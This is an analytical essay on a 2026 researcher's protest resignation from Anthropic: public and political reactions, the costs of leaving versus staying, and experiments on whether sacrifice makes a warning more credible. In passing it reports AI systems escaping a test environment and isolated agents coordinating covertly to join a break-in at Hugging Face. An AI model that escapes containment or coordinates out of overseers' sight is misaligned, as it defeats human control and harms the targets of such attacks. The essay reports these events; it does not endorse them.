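Polls that September found widespread concern about AI. *Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News, 2026) reports that most Americans polled worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) describes a Politico poll in which most people thought AI could destroy humanity. Quinnipiac found that 73% were concerned about AI as a threat to human survival, including 38% who were very concerned. In October, an AP-NORC poll found that most adults thought AI was developing too fast.

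No comparable earlier poll exists to show whether these majorities are a response to Coxon. YouGov found in October 2025, almost a year before he resigned, that 53% of Americans thought AI was likely to destroy humanity, but the two sets of questions are worded too differently to show whether that figure has risen since. The polls do show that most of the public already shared his fear.

The polls are more useful for showing what people wanted done. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% thought slowing AI development would be good, and 13% thought it would be bad. When Quinnipiac offered four options, 30% of respondents chose stopping the development of powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% chose slowing down. Quinnipiac also found that 86% favoured requiring companies to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development.

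Quinnipiac's respondents ranked the dangers differently from Coxon. People using AI to harm humanity worried 52% of them more, while 33% were more worried about AI agents acting on their own. Most respondents (74%) had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. That distrust may have helped Coxon, since he had just left one of those companies, but it could have led people to disbelieve the companies' safety promises even if he had not resigned.

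### How politicians responded

Within about two days of the resignation, Lichtenberg writes, the Republican senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell", and Senator Bernie Sanders, a progressive independent, was working on legislation to pause AI development. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for a multinational treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour MP proposed a ban on developing "out-of-control" models. None of the earlier resignations had produced such an immediate response from both sides of politics. These remarks came more than a month after the break-in and the July statement, so the resignation very probably prompted them, even if the break-in had made politicians readier to listen.

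Legislation came more slowly. Two weeks after the resignation, Lange reported that little federal action had followed. President Trump backed fast development, and the House of Representatives was in recess until November. By early December, Congress had three frontier AI proposals. Coxon may have made them easier to support, but no evidence links any of their provisions to him.

The government had also acted before he spoke. In April a version of Anthropic's Mythos model escaped a controlled test environment, and in June, according to The Next Web, the White House used national security powers to force two Anthropic models offline worldwide. Officials willing to do that hardly needed his resignation to learn that the technology could be dangerous.

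International proposals were still general. On 23 November the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called for a global framework within a year to manage AI risks, with independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported. As with the British proposals, governments had yet to negotiate the agreement he called for.

### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic had not issued a company response when The Next Web wrote about the resignation. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for an industry slowdown the same month, and Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the call. Amodei had signed the July statement on pacing, so he was already moving toward this position before Coxon left.

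Anthropic announced firmer measures on 30 November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei wrote that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. As an experiment, it would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. He asked Congress for outside testing, government power to block risky training, and a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before a much stronger model was used to help build the next one. He still opposed a general pause.

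These measures come close to what Coxon had asked for, but he was probably one influence among several. He had done pretraining research and wanted companies to stop using powerful internal models to speed up the development of their successors. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the training delay. By then Anthropic also faced the criticism that came with its share offering, including the November statement that called the company unsafe, and it had its own reasons to want rules that would bind its competitors.

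The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group Kokotajlo started, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days. Coxon's departure presumably slowed Anthropic by even less. He could have had a larger effect through the rules Amodei proposed, but only if Congress passed them and his resignation had contributed.

Coxon's clearest effect was to prompt Hubinger's reply. Hubinger could have published his estimate at any time, but he published it the day after the resignation, in answer to Coxon's post. As a result, a very large audience learned that the head of alignment science at a leading AI company saw no plan for controlling superintelligence. That information was not in the July statement, which more than 500 of Anthropic's employees had signed.

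### Whether others followed

Coxon resigned alone, so his refusal was not collective, but he tried to broaden it. In the statement quoted by Mathrubhumi, he urged fellow researchers to reconsider the rapid pace of capabilities work.

By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had quit and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. Benton left Anthropic too, and Yoshua Bengio publicly urged safety-minded staff at all the frontier companies to quit. Those who left decided separately and did not present their departures as a joint refusal. They were also few, given that Anthropic alone had more than 5,000 employees by the July LinkedIn estimate.

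If Coxon was right about his former colleagues' fatalism, his post removed one obstacle to a joint refusal by making their private fears common knowledge. But in Lohmann's model of protest, people's decisions depend on how many others they expect to act, and employees can share a fear without expecting their colleagues to resign over it. Hubinger may even have made it easier to stay by agreeing in public that the work could kill everyone and then continuing to do his job.

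## What researchers lose when they leave in protest

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger gave the public much the same account of what Anthropic's staff feared. Coxon had just resigned and would learn little more about the company, while Hubinger kept his job and could still see each new model. Researchers who leave in protest lose that access, and may also lose credibility, because critics can call them bitter, out of date or loyal to a new employer.

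### How quickly inside knowledge ages

Suppose a company's unreleased models are about six months ahead of the ones it sells. A researcher who resigns in January has seen a model that customers will be using by July. After that, the researcher's knowledge of what the company's AI can do is of little use, because outsiders can test a better model themselves. Knowledge of how managers make decisions stays useful longer, until the managers or the rules change. Facts about the past, such as a promise executives made or a test they skipped, stay true but are less useful for decisions about the next model.

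People who resign can't share everything they remember, either. Alexandra Hall Hall, a British diplomat, resigned in December 2019 because she thought her job required her to mislead Americans about Brexit. In *Should I Stay or Should I Go?* (2021), she recounts that the letter confirming her departure reminded her that the Official Secrets Act still bound her. AI researchers are usually bound by contracts rather than secrecy laws, but they too are least free to repeat the newest and most specific facts they know.

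The table shows roughly what four people who left AI companies could still offer the public, judging by what they said and where they went.

| Person | Left | After six months | After a year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| William Saunders | OpenAI, February 2024 | Past gaps in security | Past promises to staff | Past events |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | OpenAI, April 2024 | Company culture | Past promises to staff, and forecasts | Forecasts |
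| Jan Leike | OpenAI, May 2024 | OpenAI before he left | The same, a year old | The same, two years old |
| Joe Benton | Anthropic, August 2026 | Not yet reached | Not yet reached | Not yet reached |

Four months after Kokotajlo left OpenAI, Fortune (2024) asked him about the other resignations there. He described a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research on the risks of advanced AI, and said the company's communications and lobbying teams had increasing influence over what they could publish. But he could only guess why other people had left. In April 2025 his group published *AI 2027*, a forecast that set out its reasoning so that anyone could dispute it. The same month he, Saunders and ten other former employees filed a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, describing what OpenAI's leaders had told staff about control by the nonprofit parent. By July 2026 he had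 changed his forecast because of "Pacing the Frontier", which everybody could read. Like Rotblat, he owed his later influence mostly to work he did after leaving.

Saunders told the Senate about OpenAI's past security gaps seven months after he left, but he could not check whether the company had since closed them.

Leike stayed close to the most advanced models by moving to Anthropic. But he then had to keep Anthropic's secrets, and any new complaint he made about OpenAI would have helped its competitor.

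Benton left Anthropic about two weeks before he explained his reasons on 11 September. He disclosed little about its models, but he vouched for Hubinger, who had been his manager. Benton wrote that when Hubinger gives a risk above 10%, "he means it", and that Hubinger had worked on the problem for almost a decade, since before there was money in it. After researchers leave, their judgement of a former colleague's sincerity goes out of date much more slowly than their descriptions of the models.

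### How critics answer a leaver

According to Hall Hall, officials who resign on principle often hear that they were "no-hopers" with stalled careers, or that their motives were political. She interviewed several and found that they had distinguished records. Eric Rubin, a senior American diplomat, told her that a resigner might be a "One Day Wonder" who gets a few days of news coverage, and perhaps an op-ed and a think tank talk, but has no effect on policy.

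Three American diplomats resigned over the invasion of Iraq in 2003. The Foreign Service Journal's *Dissent Again* (2003) objected, fairly, that they had been working in Greece, in Mongolia and at Georgetown University, and that none seemed to have recent experience of the Middle East. Their resignations showed how strongly they felt, but they had no private information about Iraq to give. The objection would not apply to Coxon, who had helped to train the kind of models he warned about.

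Other attacks target the person's reputation, whatever they know. George Ball, an under secretary of state, argued against the Vietnam War inside the Johnson administration but did not resign. Asked why years later, he said that the president would have leaked word that "Ball had proved a total failure", according to The American Conservative's *Quitting Time?* (2026). Shapiro (1976), in *Book Review*, partly defends this tactic on the grounds that a president may be unable to rebut a critic without revealing secrets. An AI company has a similar problem when a former employee criticises a model it has not released.

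Shapiro also doubts that people who resign in protest are reliable witnesses. They have staked their reputation on being right, so they may select the facts that support them. Critics can also question their motives if they stay in the industry. Ilya Sutskever started his own AI company after leaving OpenAI, and Leike joined what Fortune (2024) called its "archrival". But a researcher who avoids this suspicion by leaving the industry, as Coxon did, loses touch with it sooner.

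### What happened to officials who resigned

The best-known attempt to measure what people lose by resigning publicly is *Resignation in Protest* (1975), by the political scientist Edward Weisband and the lawyer Thomas Franck. They studied senior American and British officials who resigned in the twentieth century. Weisband and Franck counted officials as protesters if they had criticised the government clearly, publicly and under their own names at any time from six months before resigning to two years afterwards. Shapiro's review gives the main results.

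| Later career | Left in protest | Left quietly |
|---|---|---|
| US: regained an equal or higher post | 3% | 20% |
| US: returned to government at all | 11.8% | 35.8% |
| Britain: regained an equal or higher post | 45.2% | 41.7% |

Only 8.7% of the Americans left in protest, compared with 53.8% of the British. *Muslim Ban or Otherwise* (Davis, 2017) quotes Weisband and Franck's conclusion that the likely reward in the United States was "ostracism, rather than respectability."

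The American figures for protesters may rest on very few people, since 2.9% and 11.8% match one and four people out of 34. Shapiro adds that the figures cannot show why somebody failed to return. A different party might have won the next election, or the protester might have been too disillusioned to want another post. Weisband and Franck attributed Britain's better record partly to ministers keeping their seats in Parliament after they resign. Shapiro thinks the comparison is nearly meaningless, because Britain has no separation of powers and its opposition has few other ways to challenge the government or learn what happens inside it.

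Fear of the consequences can keep people quiet even after they have left. Jill Rutter resigned as press secretary to the British chancellor, Gordon Brown, in 1997. She turned down an invitation to testify to a parliamentary committee because, she told Hall Hall, she thought she might want to work in government again.

AI researchers probably face a smaller career penalty than the American officials Weisband and Franck studied. There is only one federal government, while a researcher who falls out with one AI company can often move to another, or to a university or nonprofit. Researchers are more likely to lose their inside access than their careers.

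Weisband and Franck wanted the public to respect dissenters more, so that people would lose less by protesting. More people would then come forward with information, but each resignation would be weaker evidence of conviction, because people with milder objections would be more willing to resign. That seems better for a regulator who wants facts and can check them, but worse for a voter who can only judge sincerity.

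### The argument over staying

Bengio published his appeal to safety-minded staff in October 2026, a month after Coxon resigned. He told them that he had once believed what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved, and asked whether they were doing the same. He thought company safety teams were not slowing the race enough, partly because their work can conflict with releasing the next model. He did not expect governments to regulate in time either. He conceded that staff know far more than the public, but thought they should leave anyway.

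Researchers who leave could join LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit Bengio founded that aims to build AI that is safe by design. He wrote that Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to its work, but that it lacked time and "people like you". He was therefore recruiting as well as advising, though LawZero also answers the complaint that leavers have nowhere useful to work. A researcher who joined it would still lose sight of what OpenAI or Anthropic was doing.

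People who stay usually argue that their absence would make things worse. Robert Bork made this argument during the Watergate scandal. In October 1973 President Nixon ordered the Justice Department to fire Archibald Cox, the special prosecutor investigating the scandal. The attorney general and his deputy left in protest rather than do it. Bork, the next in line, fired Cox and stayed in office. He told Congress that the White House had already made its decision and that more resignations would only have crippled the department. Both men who left had urged him to stay. He kept the Watergate prosecutors working and appointed Cox's successor, while the departures helped force Nixon to hand over the White House tapes. The investigation may have needed both the departures and Bork's decision to stay.

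Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence can also be a reason to stay, because somebody has to find one, and the most advanced models are easier to study from inside a company that builds them. Some work can be done only there. For example, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help design the character of its Claude models, as he explains in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025).

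The blogger Scott Alexander makes the most detailed version of the argument, though he does not work at an AI company. In *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) criticises the view that companies and employees should simply "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness" (SURA). He agrees that a global pause would be best, but wants a plan in case there isn't one. If the companies most serious about alignment were six months ahead of everyone else, they could pause together just before reaching superintelligence and spend those six months on alignment research with the most capable AI available. The quality of that research would depend on who was still on their alignment teams, so the pause would achieve less if the best people had resigned years earlier.

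His plan depends on company leaders stopping when the time comes, with enormous sums at stake and rivals close behind. Employees would also have to keep their own judgement until then. Marginal Revolution's *Should You Resign?* (2026), on officials in the US government, describes how someone who would refuse one big betrayal may accept a series of small compromises, until things that once seemed intolerable seem normal. This is hard to notice in yourself, which is why Bengio's confession about his own reasoning is probably the strongest part of his appeal.

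Feaver (2017) argues in *A Cure Worse Than Most Diseases* that advocates of resigning in protest understate its drawbacks and exaggerate its benefits. He is writing about military officers, who can already give advice within the chain of command. AI researchers have weaker protection, and the events at OpenAI in October 2026 suggest that they can also lose their jobs for giving advice internally.

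### The three researchers OpenAI fired

On 1 October 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. A week later the three published a letter to the company's oversight groups, including its Safety and Security Committee, denying that they had mishandled sensitive information. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) quotes their fear that the way OpenAI had talked about the firings had made former colleagues "afraid to speak".

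OpenAI replied that an investigation had found "they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but did not say what the three had shared. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives the researchers' side. Korbak said OpenAI had objected to the way he communicated with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. According to the letter, he had removed sensitive details before sharing anything. He believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

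Outsiders can't tell which account is right, and both may be partly true. Korbak could have been doing his job and still have shared more than the rules allowed. OpenAI's remaining staff can't tell either. If they don't know which conversations with METR are safe, the cautious response is to have fewer of them, whatever the company intended. OpenAI had also fired two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, in 2024 for alleged leaks (The Decoder, *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*).

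Formal protection for dissent doesn't remove all the risk. After Vietnam the US State Department set up a Dissent Channel, and it promises staff who use it a written reply and protection from retaliation. Rubin and twelve colleagues used the channel in 1993 to object to policy on Bosnia. Their memo leaked, the secretary of state met them, and none of them suffered for it. But Rubin told Hall Hall that dissenters can get a bad "corridor reputation" and miss the postings they need to stay in the service. Harry Kopp, a former official, estimated that staff had sent about ten messages a year and that only a handful had affected policy.

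Some people refuse an order and let their employer fire them. Sally Yates, the acting attorney general, did this in January 2017 when she objected to President Trump's travel ban. Davis points out that she wrote her memo while she held the office, so it carried an authority that a later explanation would have lacked.

### Outside evaluators and the people who talk to them

Independent evaluators can give the public current inside information. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. In late August, METR reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated AI agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. An employee who had left in June could not have revealed any of this.

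Benton joined METR for a related reason. He doubts that politicians will agree to restrain AI development while "the frontier is invisible to everyone outside the companies", and he wants to show that independent checks are possible. If METR keeps getting access, he may know more about frontier AI after two years than he would have as an ordinary former employee. METR also benefits if people accept his argument, but it can publish evidence that doesn't depend on trusting him.

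Evaluators depend on the companies too. A company can limit what evaluators see, and evaluators may have to keep some of it confidential. They also need staff who will answer their questions candidly and tell them what to ask about. If Korbak's account is right, OpenAI punished him for doing that. The three researchers urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let in outside safety monitors.

Under the whistleblower laws that followed the 2024 letter, an employee can instead report a danger to officials and stay in the job to see what happens next. Senior staff can sometimes speak publicly. The day before Coxon resigned, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned that the world was unprepared for what was coming, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). A junior researcher who said the same would probably get less attention and run more risk.

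### When leaving is worth most

People can resign in protest from the same employer only once, so timing matters. Benjamin Wittes, a legal commentator, argued in 2016 that officials worried about Trump should not resign in advance, because resigning over a specific abuse would do more to turn the public against it. Clark (2021), in *Should We Stay or Should We Go*, studied more than a hundred principled resignations from the Trump administration. Most of the letters and articles she describes explained the writer's moral reasons for leaving. A spokesman for the immigration service was more useful because he made claims that reporters could investigate. He said that the service's acting head and the attorney general had made misleading statements about raids, and that officials had asked him to deflect questions about them.

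Suppose that resigning now with a general warning is worth 1 to the public, and resigning later with specific evidence is worth 5. Each year that a worried employee stays, there is a 30% chance of finding such evidence and a 20% chance of losing the opportunity, through a transfer, a dismissal or simply getting used to the work. The employee then has a 60% chance of eventually finding the evidence, so waiting is worth 3 on average. If the yearly chance of losing the opportunity is 60% instead, the employee succeeds only a third of the time, and waiting is worth about 1.7, which is still more than leaving now. Neither figure includes any harm the employee's own work does in the meantime.

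David Robinson's resignation from OpenAI falls between the two. He had led transparency work on its safety team, and he used the attention his resignation drew to argue in The Atlantic that AI companies should run like nuclear plants, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*. His experience made the proposal worth hearing. Because the proposal did not depend on secrets, it will not go out of date as quickly as news about a particular model.

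Staff can also threaten to resign together and stay if the employer gives way. In March 2004, Justice Department leaders threatened to quit if President George W. Bush renewed a surveillance programme they had concluded was illegal, and he changed it. In January 2021, Justice Department appointees made a similar threat, and President Trump dropped his plan to replace the acting attorney general and use the department to overturn the election. Clark thinks such threats work when many high-profile officials make them. By contrast, six of the twenty members of Trump's HIV/AIDS council resigned in June 2017, and he fired the rest six months later.

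Researchers who successfully threaten to leave keep their jobs, access and influence, but outsiders may not learn of the threat at the time. The threat works because the researchers are hard to replace, and it becomes a public signal only later, if at all. OpenAI's employees showed how strong such a threat could be in 2023, when most of them threatened to leave unless Sam Altman returned. Fortune reported that around half of the company's safety-focused staff had left by August 2024, but they left one by one over several months. If they had gone to Altman together beforehand, they might have won something specific in return for staying.

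A threat to resign also needs the right occasion. Critics of George Shultz, Reagan's secretary of state, complained that he had threatened to resign when his personal honour was at stake but not over the secret sale of arms to Iran, according to an account from Brown University. Harold Ickes, a cabinet secretary under Roosevelt and Truman, had the opposite failing of threatening too often. By Truman's account, he had been notorious for "resigning" under Roosevelt whenever he didn't get his way, and when he left in protest in 1946, Truman put it down to vanity.

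## Experiments on whether personal cost makes experts more believable

Jacob Coxon gave up his unvested shares in Anthropic, and Daniel Kokotajlo was ready to lose about $1.7 million. We can't tell from their departures alone how much the sacrifice made their warnings more believable. Experimenters can come closer to measuring this by giving different people the same message and changing one fact about the speaker. Most of these experiments have used advice on energy and climate, comparing speakers who follow their own advice with speakers who don't.

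### Solar panels in Connecticut

Between 2012 and 2015, a campaign promoted home solar panels in 56 Connecticut towns. Each town had a volunteer "ambassador" who encouraged neighbours to install them, and about a third of the ambassadors installed panels through the campaign themselves. *Credibility-Enhancing Displays Promote the Provision of Non-Normative Public Goods* (Kraft-Todd, Bollinger and colleagues, 2018) found that about 19 more households per town installed panels where the ambassador had done so. The estimate is rough, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 34.

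Ambassadors who bought panels may have been keener or had better local installers. The researchers tried to rule out these explanations by looking at the ambassadors' roofs, since shade and roof structure affect whether someone can install panels but presumably not how well they campaign. When the researchers counted only the differences in installation that roofs could explain, the estimated gain rose to about 27 households.

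The experiments tested a theory that people judge what others believe by watching for acts that would help someone who holds the belief but hurt someone who doesn't. For example, eating a wild mushroom is better evidence that it is safe than recommending it. Spence's argument about schooling uses the same logic.

The team then ran three online experiments with 1,805 participants in total. In the first, 200 people read an appeal from an ambassador who had either installed panels or chosen not to, then rated from 1 to 7 how likely they were to install panels themselves. The average was 5.06 when the ambassador had installed panels and 3.97 when the ambassador had not. The gap is three-quarters of a standard deviation (a measure of how much individual answers vary), a large effect for changing one detail.

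In the second experiment, 399 people were also told that they had overheard the ambassador speaking privately for or against solar power. Their answers then depended mostly on the overheard remark. They averaged 4.89 when the ambassador had no panels but privately believed in them, and 2.46 when the ambassador had panels but privately doubted them. Installing panels still helped, but the effect shrank to a quarter of a standard deviation.

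The second experiment suggests that a personal sacrifice persuades people mainly by showing them what the speaker really thinks. If so, a resignation does little to persuade people who already believe the researcher is sincere. Newport, for example, believes that Anthropic's worried staff mean what they say but still thinks they are wrong.

The third experiment repeated the first with 1,206 people and four rarer habits, such as buying only used goods or replacing a lawn with more sustainable plants. The effect was smaller, at a third of a standard deviation.

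Installing solar panels is an imperfect stand-in for resigning. With the subsidies available at the time, most buyers could expect to save money within a few years, so an ambassador who installed panels was showing confidence in a purchase. Coxon's act left him worse off financially whether or not he was right about AI. The Connecticut results are good evidence that people trust advocates who act on their own advice, but they don't show that losing money by doing so makes advocates more believable.

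### Climate researchers' own energy use

Shahzeen Attari, David Krantz and Elke Weber asked whether people take advice from a climate researcher who doesn't follow it. In two online surveys, about 3,000 Americans read about a fictional talk on saving energy. Participants cared less about the speaker's flights than about a large home that used a lot of energy, according to Indiana University's *IU research shows climate scientists are more credible* (2016). Buying carbon offsets partly restored the speaker's standing.

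In *Climate change communicators' carbon footprints affect their audience's policy support* (2019), Attari, Krantz and Weber repeated their test with 3,646 people and added a question about public policy. They scored credibility from −1 to +1. A speaker with a modest home and green electricity averaged 0.51, and one with a large home and a high energy bill averaged 0.07, compared with 0.55 and 0.00 in the first study.

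Part of that gap comes from the credibility measure itself. One of its six items asked whether the researcher's behaviour matched the advice, something participants had just read about. That item could account for at most 0.33 of the 0.44 difference, so at least a quarter of the gap must come from the other five, which asked about things like sincerity and the quality of the advice.

People who found the speaker credible were far more willing to follow the advice. In the researchers' model, 32% of people at the bottom of the credibility scale would intend to save energy at home, compared with 92% at the top. But the researchers randomly assigned the speaker's energy use, not how much each participant trusted him. Some people were probably more inclined to trust a climate scientist and to save energy before they read anything.

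The speaker's home energy use changed his credibility by 22% of the length of its scale, but changed support for most of the policies he recommended by only about 5%. For five of the six policies, including a carbon tax and more nuclear power, support was about 0.2 points lower on a five-point scale when he used a lot of energy at home. For the sixth, renewable energy, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

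A second study, with 1,772 people, is more encouraging for people who now warn about technology they helped build. Some participants learned that the researcher used to fly constantly or live wastefully but had since changed. His credibility recovered to about the level of someone with a small footprint, even when he had only partly reformed. Audiences may likewise forgive a researcher's years of work on AI models once that researcher has stopped.

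The 2019 study and the solar experiments both compared a speaker who followed the advice with one who openly didn't. Neither included a speaker whose conduct went unmentioned, so the results could mean that people reward consistency, punish hypocrisy, or both. If people mainly punish hypocrisy, the findings apply less to researchers who leave AI companies than to those who warn of extinction and keep building AI. Both also recruited participants through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for paid tasks, and in the 2019 sample liberals outnumbered conservatives by nearly three to one.

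### Advocacy, party politics and protest

Refusing to do a kind of work also takes a side in public, which could make an expert look biased. John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University tested whether advocacy has this effect in 2014, using a fictional climate scientist named Dave Wilson. Pacific Standard's *Scientists Can Also Be Advocates Without Losing Credibility* reports a sample of 1,235 Americans. Each read a short biography of Wilson and one Facebook post. According to Eos, the posts reflected six levels of advocacy.

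Wilson's credibility did not fall when he called for action on climate change, or even when he argued for cutting emissions from coal-fired power plants. It fell only when he recommended building more nuclear plants. Conservatives found him less credible whether or not he advocated anything. One of the researchers cautioned in The Conversation that the study had not tested partisan statements and that participants rated all the posts as more scientific than political.

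Advocacy can even raise an expert's credibility. In *The effect of advocacy on perceived credibility of climate scientists*, Van Sebille, Weel and colleagues (2026) gave almost 1,000 Dutch people a text about greener gardens in either a neutral or an advocating tone, and the advocating version raised the author's credibility overall. But gardens are a much less contentious subject than nuclear power or whether a company should stop building its main product, so the result may not carry over to those subjects.

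Taking a side between parties is riskier. The journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden in the 2020 presidential election. Semafor's *Nature discovers its 2020 endorsement of Joe Biden backfired* (2023) describes an experiment by Zhang (2023) in which about 2,000 voters read the endorsement and another 2,000 did not. Trump supporters who read it trusted *Nature* much less and were less likely to request its information about COVID. Biden supporters' trust hardly changed. Trust fell more among people who had thought *Nature* unlikely to endorse a candidate.

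Zhang also found a smaller fall in Trump supporters' trust in American scientists generally. Papadopoulos, Karatzas and Martin (2024) reanalysed the data and confirmed the damage to the journal, but found weaker evidence of damage to scientists as a whole. Refusals over AI have so far avoided this problem, since Ted Cruz and Bernie Sanders both reacted to Coxon with alarm. If refusing to work on AI came to look like one party's position, the other party's voters might discount it.

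Street protest is closer to refusal because it can involve personal sacrifice. In *Out of the labs and into the streets*, Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron (2025) gave 2,856 Americans descriptions of a protest against oil and gas drilling. The protest was either a legal march or civil disobedience, and an environmental scientist endorsed it, took part in it, or was not mentioned. Neither the scientist's endorsement nor participation reduced support for drilling. Euronews (2025) reported that the scientist's involvement did not appear to affect their trustworthiness or the credibility of environmental science, and that people supported the activists more when they marched legally.

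A scientist risks far more by joining an illegal protest, which can lead to arrest, than by endorsing it. The experiment was therefore a rare comparison of a riskier act with a safer one for the same cause, and scientists gained no extra credibility from the riskier act. This may be because readers already assumed that an environmental scientist who endorsed the protest was sincere, which would fit the solar experiment with the overheard remark.

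*Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists' activism* (2026) points out that the protest study had no version with a scientist who did no activism, so the study can't show whether activism reduces scientists' credibility. The paper also describes a survey, taken just before and after the 2017 March for Science rallies, in which liberals' attitudes toward scientists improved and conservatives' worsened.

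### Who delivers a warning about AI

Experiments on AI messages have focused more on the content than on the speaker. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that messages about jobs, relationships or mental health raise concern more than messages about extinction.

In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) gave 2,142 Americans good, bad or no news about AI's effect on the environment, and attributed the news to either a scientist or a journalist. On a scale from −100 to 100, bad news lowered people's view of AI's environmental effect by 28 points when it came from the scientist and 30 when it came from the journalist. The messenger made a significant difference to only one of more than a dozen outcomes, a preference between two kinds of fridge.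 Support for regulating AI companies rose by about 5 points after bad news, so here too beliefs moved much further than policy views.

However, the two messengers differed only slightly. The journalist was reporting on scientists' findings, and neither messenger worked for an AI company or had anything to lose.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes an experiment in which 111 AI experts each read one of four texts, assigned at random. The writers included Stuart Russell, a leading academic, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI had fired. Each writer made a different argument, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the writer from the effect of the argument.

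In July 2026, moderators in focus groups run by the research firm Engagious cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as a reason to fear catastrophe. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. In August the firm replaced the three executives' warnings with the story, new to most participants, of OpenAI's test models breaking into Hugging Face, and the script became much more persuasive.

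The firm changed other parts of the script at the same time and did not assign people to versions at random, so the comparison is only suggestive. But it fits the earlier cases, in which people who gave outsiders something they could check were harder to dismiss. Participants supported the six rules Engagious described whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so a warning may not need to frighten voters to win their support for regulation.

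Studies of whistleblowers offer some clues about employees' credibility. *The impact of anonymous, two-way, computer-mediated communication on perceived whistleblower credibility* (2020) found that anonymous whistleblowers were less credible than named ones. The 267 people who signed "Pacing the Frontier" anonymously may therefore be less credible than if they had given their names. Preliminary results from another experiment, *Examining Audience Trust of Official Source and Whistleblower Information Disclosure*, showed that conservatives trusted whistleblowers more than official sources, while liberals did the opposite. An employee might therefore persuade some people whom executives did not.

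A Future of Life Institute poll (2025) found that Americans trust AI researchers at universities and nonprofits, among others, for guidance on AI safety, though one in five trusted nobody. Researchers who leave a company for a university or nonprofit may gain some trust from the move itself, separately from anything they gave up.

No published experiment appears to have compared people's responses to the same AI warning from a current employee, a former employee, a company head and an academic, or varied whether the speaker made a sacrifice.

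### An experiment that would answer the question

The experiment would attribute the same warning, word for word, to four possible speakers. Each speaker would appear in three versions, one in which the speaker gave something up, one in which the speaker openly gave up nothing, and one that did not mention money. Comparing the first two versions with the third would show whether people reward sacrifice or punish its absence, which the climate and solar studies could not show.

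| Speaker | Gave something up | Gave up nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Current employee | Turned down a $500,000 bonus for work on a new model | Accepted the bonus |
| Former employee | Left before $500,000 of shares vested | Left after the shares vested |
| Company head | Turned down a $500,000 bonus for launching a new model | Accepted the bonus |
| Academic | Turned down a $500,000 consulting contract with the company | Accepted the contract |

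Losing the same $500,000 is a somewhat smaller sacrifice for a chief executive than for an engineer. The researchers could ask participants how large a sacrifice they thought the speaker had made and take that into account.

Participants would then answer separate questions about whether the speaker was sincere, whether the speaker knew things the public didn't, how likely a disaster was, and whether they supported a particular law. Because climate science is mostly public, the existing studies can measure trust in the speaker's sincerity but barely test the effect of private information, which is much of what an AI insider has to offer. Participants should also be able to act, for example by writing to their representative, because most of the existing studies record only opinions and intentions. A second survey a month later would show whether any effect lasted, which the carbon-footprint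 research had not established as of 2019.

An experiment with about 400 people per group would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of a fifth of a standard deviation, roughly the size of the carbon-footprint effect on policy support. Twelve groups and a control group that read no warning would require about 5,200 people, which is affordable for an online survey. Detecting an effect half as large would require four times as many.

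None of the experiments above compared one person's refusal with a group's, so testing collective refusal would require new versions. Participants could read that twelve researchers had resigned, with no total given, or that twelve out of fifteen or twelve out of 5,000 had. If people ignored the totals, organisers would gain little by publishing them, even though the totals should matter.

Attari and colleagues cite research showing that legislators respond far more to organised activists, on average, than to public opinion, so results from ordinary voters may not predict what Congress would do. Legislators are also harder to study. Researchers could send all 535 congressional offices a briefing on AI risk and count the requests for a meeting. Half the briefings would describe a group of employees who had signed a letter, and the other half a group of the same size who had resigned. If 10%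 of offices asked for a meeting after reading about the letter, about 18% would have to ask after reading about the resignations for the study to have a good chance of detecting the difference. The briefings would also have to be true, and no large group of AI researchers has yet resigned together over risk.
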